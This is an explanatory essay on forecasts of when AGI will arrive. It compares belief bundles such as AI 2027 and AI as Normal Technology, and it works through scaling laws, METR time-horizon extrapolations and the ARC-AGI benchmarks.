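# The linked beliefs behind forecasts of when AGI will arrive

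## What an AGI forecast contains and which beliefs come with it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. AI companies, academics, professional forecasters and prediction websites publish estimates of when it will arrive, ranging from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. Forecasters call these estimates timelines. Short timelines put AGI within about ten years, and long ones put it several decades away. People with short timelines also tend to believe that more computing power will keep producing more capable systems, that AI will gain the abilities it still lacks within a few years, and that AI will speed up the research that produces its successors. People with long timelines tend to doubt most of this, and many add that an economy takes decades to absorb a new technology, whatever the laboratories achieve.

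### Odds, conditions and the choice of event

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates, though people usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. In an August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, gave a 60% chance that an "Automated Coder" would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. (An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.) His median is therefore before January 2030, but quoting only the median would leave out the 20% chance he gives to the event happening after January 2035 or never. The group's computer model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, and Halstead lowered both because they seemed too confident to him.

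Distributions like his have a long right tail, with a good deal of probability spread thinly over many late years. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed this partly to its expectation that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years, so that each year brings less progress. The long tail puts the median later than the most likely single year, which has caused some public confusion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement with two of their critics, gives those medians as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

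Forecasts also carry conditions, which newspaper summaries tend to omit. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has given dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, AGI will arrive later than forecast, but that will not make the forecast wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with an accurate record on short-range questions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median probability that this condition would be met was 80%. An expert who gave these two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be some way after 2050.

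Forecasts also differ in which event they date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) lists half a dozen events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first system with some particular capability, humans dropping out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. Some forecasters instead date a jump in economic growth, which cannot begin until firms have put the technology to work. Even the word AGI can refer to several events. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could meet that standard and still do worse than good professionals in dozens of occupations.

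### Where the dates stand in 2026

Three groups supply most of the figures people cite. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May. Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, runs one question on "weakly general AI" and another on the first general AI system, each with its own list of tests. The Metaculus dates below come from its July 2026 question list. The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) covers the Automated Coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from November, gives much earlier dates for two stronger systems.

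| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a fixed set of tests, among them a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system: a harder set of tests, including a long adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
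| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), given arrival before 2100 |

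Definitions explain some of this spread. On Metaculus alone, moving from the easier set of tests to the harder one adds four years. But definitions cannot explain the widest gap in the table. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best humans, which is if anything a higher bar than the 90th percentile, yet its forecasters think it may well exist before 2028. The Institute's experts put the easier event more than twenty years later. Timing explains part of the difference, because the panel answered half a year before the November forecast. But even in August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so most of the gap must come from what the two groups believe about the world.

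The November dates are also the least settled. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In the same month, Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that the tasks AI completes there are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company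 had not released comparable detail. Neither conclusion refutes the other, because they rest largely on evidence from different companies.

Company leaders also give dates, usually with looser definitions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (October 2026). In April, he had said that researchers still needed to solve continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning. A forecaster can see serious gaps like these and still expect AGI soon if they believe the gaps will close quickly.

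### Cruxes and bundles

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast. Plenty of lively disagreements fail this test, and a calculation of Kokotajlo's shows the difference. In the August update of the AI Futures Project he worked with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. His median guess was that uplift stood at 2, that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. If *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

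*d* × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.25 × *d*.

With *d* at five months, this comes to about 21 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028. If a critic persuades him that the doubling time is ten months, the wait becomes 42 months and the date slips to early 2030. If the critic instead persuades him that an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 40, twice what he thought, the date slips by only about five months. For someone who reasons this way, the doubling time is much more of a crux than the threshold.

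A belief bundle is a set of beliefs on different questions that the same people tend to hold together. The beliefs may support one another logically, or they may be otherwise unrelated. Two bundles are better documented than any others because their authors both set them out at length in April 2025 and have argued with each other ever since.

The first belongs to *AI 2027*, which extrapolates from scaling trends. The AI Futures Project's later model assumes that capability rises by a constant amount with every tenfold increase in training compute, on top of steady gains from better software. The five forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* see no reason why human ability should be anywhere near the limit of intelligence. One of them, Scott Alexander, has argued that evolution on the savanna put no particular pressure on humans to be good at forecasting elections, so a machine could well be much better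 at it. The five accept that today's systems lack abilities, and agreed in the joint statement in Asterisk that AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. But they thought such flaws would probably disappear within ten years, and perhaps within five. The belief that shortens their timeline most is that once AI systems can do all of AI research, progress accelerates sharply and any missing abilities arrive soon afterwards. They expect diffusion, the spread of a technology into firms and daily work, to stay gradual until that point. After it, they think AI can move to new tasks faster than people can, and the usual obstacles no longer slow diffusion.

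The second bundle of beliefs comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor say that capabilities may keep advancing rapidly and that AI may soon master existing benchmarks. But they deny that scaling up language models in a laboratory will produce an AI that can replace a human across the board. They think that would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast it can happen. They attribute human intelligence more to tools and accumulated knowledge than to biology, so they think better AI also makes humans more capable, and they expect AI to far outperform well-equipped humans at few tasks. The missing abilities look hard to them because high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a system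 can do a job, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They expect diffusion to be the last and slowest step, with separate delays at each of its stages. They offer no date for AGI and doubt that anyone would be sure of recognising it, but applying the Forecasting Research Institute's definition to their view would put the date after 2075.

### The puzzle

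In their follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe the two positions as worldviews. Each has its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and these "form a tight bundle". They warn that mixing the two risks inconsistency, and that their own view, if wrong, is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. They also say the two camps disagree about which questions are cruxes. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better, as decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their original essay because they think the obstacles lie outside the AI system and no improvement in its design would remove them. However, they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it, which makes it something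 of a crux for them too, in the ordinary sense of the word.

If people disagree on four or five questions, settling one of them should bring their dates somewhat closer. It seldom seems to, though this still needs testing and the evidence so far is mixed. With some of the arguments, people could agree on a point and still keep their dates. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a sceptic who shows that benchmarks measure only tidy, checkable tasks and that many hurdles remain. An opponent can grant all of this and keep an early date, since mathematics and coding are tidy and checkable, and those are the skills AI needs to speed up AI research. On the other side of the debate, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that the disappointment was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to drop it.

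A single finding can evidently move a forecast by years. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 within weeks, and METR's report was the largest single cause. But the change moved his forecast further from those of the experts who say 2050, and it is unclear from this case whether any finding would bring the two groups closer.

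## How belief in scaling leads to short timelines

Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while leaving the basic method alone. Believing that this works does not by itself give anyone a date. To get from there to AGI within ten years, a forecaster has to accept five claims, each with an assumption of its own:

1. A model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount as training compute grows. This assumes that the curve researchers have measured so far continues.
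2. Lower error brings broad ability. This assumes that a system cannot predict well enough without general skill.
3. Compute and the efficiency of algorithms keep growing at recent rates. This assumes that money, chips, electricity and data hold out.
4. The growth brings AI up to the level of human researchers within a few years. This assumes that somebody can say where on the curve that level lies.
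5. Automated researchers then speed up whatever remains. This assumes that research is short mainly of the kind of work they can do.

### Where the argument comes from

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), made the historical case for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge of the problem into their systems, and that general methods using more computation later beat those systems. The essay does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

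A year later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) put numbers on language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and found that it followed a power law in training compute *C*:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each cut of 11% costs ten times as much as the one before. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

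*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

*E* is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and *A* and *B* are constants. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that data mattered as much as model size, and that companies had been building models too large for their data. In its main test, a model with 70 billion parameters beat one four times its size that was trained with the same amount of compute.

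Neither formula predicts what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. After GPT-3 turned out to have skills that nobody had trained it for, Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a model first learns spelling and grammar, because these improve its predictions most. Once it has mastered these, it can improve further only by following the arithmetic, the plot or the reasoning in the text, so the last small reductions in loss may bring the most valuable abilities. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not predict which ability will appear at which loss.

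Ajeya Cotra avoided that problem in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by estimating how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. She used several biological quantities as rough guides, or anchors. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while evolution may have used 10⁴¹ to produce that brain. Weighing these and other anchors gave her a median of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, training runs would reach the higher figure 17 years after the lower one, and much later if growth slows. They had passed the lower figure by 2023 without producing AGI. Somebody who fully believes in scaling can therefore still have a long timeline, if they think the required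 amount of compute is very large.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, drew a much earlier date from similar trends in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year. He argued that the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a good high-school student, and that a similar jump by 2027 could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job. Hundreds of millions of these automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

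His growth rates were close to other estimates from the same year. The comparison with schoolchildren is weaker. Abram Demski, who leans towards short timelines, made a similar comparison with school grades in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who does not lean that way. Benson-Tilsen objected that models learn mostly from text written by people, so progress might well stall within the human range. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

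### What has kept the trend going

Demski still expects progress to continue, because companies have changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. He describes each change as raising a ceiling. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people write in large quantities. In late 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings of a model's answers, which raised the ceiling to what people can recognise as good. From September 2024 it also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics and programming, this removes the need for a human example or judge. The same models also reason at length before answering, so companies can now use extra compute for inference (running a model) as well as training.

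It is hard to say whether this history supports the belief in scaling. Strictly defined, scaling doesn't change the method, but the method has changed twice in important ways. A sceptic can fairly say that scaling up text prediction was not enough. But people with short timelines usually rely on a looser claim, that companies will keep finding ways to turn more compute into more ability, and so far companies have. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs and far more reinforcement learning would bring a leap in 2025, but that progress on METR's software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

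The physical limits leave room for several more years of growth. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production the tightest constraints. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), expected developers to exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Training on problems with checkable answers eases that shortage much more in some fields than in others. If spending kept multiplying every year after 2030, it would take up an implausible share of the world economy. Someone who accepts the scaling argument should therefore concentrate their probability of AGI arriving in the next few years, and should expect slower progress toward it if 2032 passes without AGI.

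The strongest new evidence in 2026 concerned automated research and came from the METR report that moved Lifland's forecast. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The estimate of a doubled pace drew on Anthropic's capability index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, though it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own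 AI.

These findings surprised even some people with short timelines. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's progress roughly doubled. Even if staff exaggerate, something besides their output seems to be limiting the pace, and a later section discusses what that might be.

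### Working out a date from time horizons

Loss is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, so since 2025 many forecasters have extrapolated time horizons instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes:

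*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

*P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours or more. Suppose that AGI, or at least an AI able to take over research, requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. If *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

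*d* × log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 × *d*.

METR's original data, for 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR (2026), with a larger set of tasks, found 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. A doubling time of four months gives a wait of 28 months and a date in September 2028, while seven months gives a wait of 49 months and a date in June 2030. People argue fiercely about the rate of progress, but these two rates give dates less than two years apart.

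Lower starting points make less difference than one might expect. The table shows the wait from the date of each measurement.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours: METR's tasks, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 4 hours: METR's tasks, 80% success | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 1.6 hours: the 16 hours cut tenfold, since people who know a project work faster | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |
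| 16 minutes: Naam's adjusted figure for research work at OpenAI, 80% success | 12.9 | 51 months | 90 months |

The last row starts from a horizon sixty times shorter than the first row's, but if the horizon doubles every four months, this adds only two years to the forecast. Naam, who collected the real-world figure to show that the benchmark is misleading, concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. This is why criticisms of a model's present ability, even accurate ones, seldom trouble people with short timelines.

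The measurements are rough. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left METR little evidence for setting an upper limit. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the times for the rest. It now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with those tasks, so the starting point of the example is already at the edge of what METR can measure with them. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated newer models indirectly, using Anthropic's capability index, and put the best available ones at 30 to 40 hours, which would mean one more doubling since the spring.

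The doubling time is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

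Doubling the time a task takes humans may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, and that beyond this range difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed most of the easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. Those years alone are therefore a poor basis for extrapolation, but the rapid growth since then is more impressive because each doubling was harder to achieve.

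### Whether a horizon measures progress to AGI

All of these calculations assume that a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would mean an AI could do a year of a researcher's work, which METR does not claim. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it compares AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

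Critics have built on these admissions. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition and that few punish mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and biased to support the results. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% bar, arguing that reliability has been the main weakness of such systems and that a 50% success rate does not test it. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If that held everywhere, a stricter bar would only delay the date by a fixed amount, as in the second row of the table.

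It may not hold outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates of agents on its researchers' own tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two points for each month gives a rough comparison:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
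|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Success rose on both groups of tasks, but proportionally more on the longer ones, so the fitted curve became flatter. In March the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, and by October it was an eighth. Extrapolating the 50% row gives a 2,000-hour horizon at the end of 2030, while the 80% row gives one in 2046, close to the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels.

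This calculation is too weak a basis for adopting either date. Each curve is drawn through only two points, the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, and researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The calculation does show where the decades come from. The disagreement is over whether AI is becoming reliable at ordinary work as quickly as it is gaining the ability to complete long tasks occasionally, and seven months of data from one company cannot settle that. Naam's conclusion that real-world progress is far slower than the benchmark trend relies on the 80% threshold.

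The kind of task matters as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run its models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

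This weakens the argument that checkable skills are enough to speed up AI research, which also involves designing good evaluations and choosing what to investigate next. But Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled while people still supplied most of that judgement. The evidence so far fits a large speed-up with humans in charge better than it fits research without them. The shortest timelines depend on AI doing research without humans soon after that speed-up.

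### The cost of longer tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a time horizon measures what an agent can do regardless of cost. If developers reach longer horizons partly by spending more on inference for each task, the trend overstates what agents can do economically, and it should slow once budgets stop growing so quickly.

Spending on agents has grown. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, about twice as much as in September. METR has tried to measure value for money directly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six models work on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The best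 agents were cheaper than people only on budgets up to $3,300, or about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. Two older models made no real progress.

The costs Ord points to would delay automation more than prevent it. The price of a given level of ability has been falling, and competing companies will pay a lot for speed. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. Ord's objection is stronger against forecasts that extend the horizon trend through many more doublings, since each doubling may cost more than the last.

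### Ideas as an input

Benson-Tilsen's more basic objection is that a mind able to form its own concepts needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and he thinks humans have discovered only a few. Companies are increasing compute much faster than they are finding deep ideas about intelligence. Such ideas often have to come one after another, so hiring more researchers helps only a little. His evidence is that models do badly on truly novel problems and need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. He doesn't think the growing list of tasks AI can do is enough reason to expect it to become inventive. If he is right, AI's time horizon could pass 2,000 hours on familiar kinds of work while AGI is still decades away.

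Demski agrees that most of these shortcomings are real but doubts that they are fundamental. Researchers have trained models of the same general type on roughly as much text as a child hears, and with some design changes these models matched GPT-2. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example. He adds that researchers lose little when an attempt to improve AI fails, so they can keep trying until something works. And they may not need to find every missing idea themselves, if AI becomes good enough at research to find the rest.

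The first of these replies shows only that data efficiency can improve, since GPT-2 was a weak model by current standards. The last one matters most, and it makes the forecast depend almost entirely on automated research. The forecast then assumes that AI will produce useful ideas before it has the inventiveness that Benson-Tilsen thinks it lacks. The contest with the small language model is a modest test of that assumption. The maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

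### Sutton's later view

Sutton does not share the conclusion that many readers drew from his essay. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. He said the models have no goals of their own in the world and do not learn from experience as they go (see the later section on missing capabilities). He granted that they use a great deal of computation, in line with the bitter lesson. But they also draw heavily on human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

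Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly gives Sutton what he wants, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But the model still starts from human text, and most of its learning stops when the company releases it. Sutton can therefore firmly believe that general methods with more compute will win, while denying that today's language models are the right general method. In his view, growth in compute can't be used to forecast when AGI will arrive until somebody finds a better method.

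## What people take intelligence to be, and the date each view implies

Sutton and people with short timelines disagree about what counts as intelligence, as do other forecasters. A forecaster's view of intelligence can lead to a later predicted date by setting a harder target, or by implying that current methods do not lead to it.

Setting a harder target for AGI usually delays a forecast less than deciding that current methods can't reach it. If a forecaster is waiting for a 2,000-hour time horizon and expects horizons to double every four months, raising the target tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. If the forecaster instead decides that current methods will never get there, and that researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a method that will, the median wait for the discovery alone is more than 13 years. At 20% a year, the median wait is about three years, so rejecting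 current methods need not put AGI decades away.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what well-known informal definitions of intelligence had in common. They settled on an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Their formula is

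*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^−*K*(*μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, and *Υ*(*π*) is its "universal intelligence".
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *μ*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20.

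Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does very well in one environment and badly in nearly all others, so its *Υ* is very low. A simple program that only records which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate *Υ* exactly, since no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by running agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weighting matters for forecasting because a busy office takes a very long program to describe and so counts for almost nothing beside a simple game.

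Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't specify a human level of intelligence, so a forecaster has to add a comparison with people and a rate of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* does this informally. It defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, extrapolates recent trends, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Legg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On this view it doesn't matter how a system gets its results, so a language model that improves at thousands of tasks is getting closer to AGI. But forecasters who only count tasks leave out part of the definition, because the agent in the formula isn't told which environment it is in and has to learn as it goes.

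### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet puts that learning at the centre. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills it was not prepared for. Leaving out some technical terms, his measure averages the following over a range of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising to the task) / (prior knowledge + experience)

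*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet's distinction between intelligence, which is a process, and skill, which is its output. If two systems reach the same skill but one needed a thousand times as much knowledge and practice, that one gets a thousandth of the intelligence score. A company could therefore raise its model's skill every year by training on more data without making it any more intelligent. For anyone who accepts this, rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that AGI is near.

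Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure the process. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, and memorised text helps very little. Language models scored 5% or less until 2024. In December of that year OpenAI's o3 reached 76%, and 88% when it used about 170 times as much compute.

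ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles designed to resist that kind of brute force. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on the private puzzles. Early in 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 80% on the test. However, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar scores differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

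ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved all 135 games, and every leading model scored below 1%.

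### What the 2026 results changed

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. The Adapter run also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

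OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning. Some of the low scores in the spring were therefore due to models being unable to retain their reasoning.

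The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. Even the lower score is less of a failure than it looks, because an AI that solved every level but needed 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%.

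Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in April, when every model still scored below 1%, Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within months. On the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls it a step change in how efficiently a model learns. But Chollet has never treated one test as final. His criterion for AGI is that people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. If that pattern continues, his criterion could be met soon, but the pattern doesn't show how many other kinds of easy task people might still think of.

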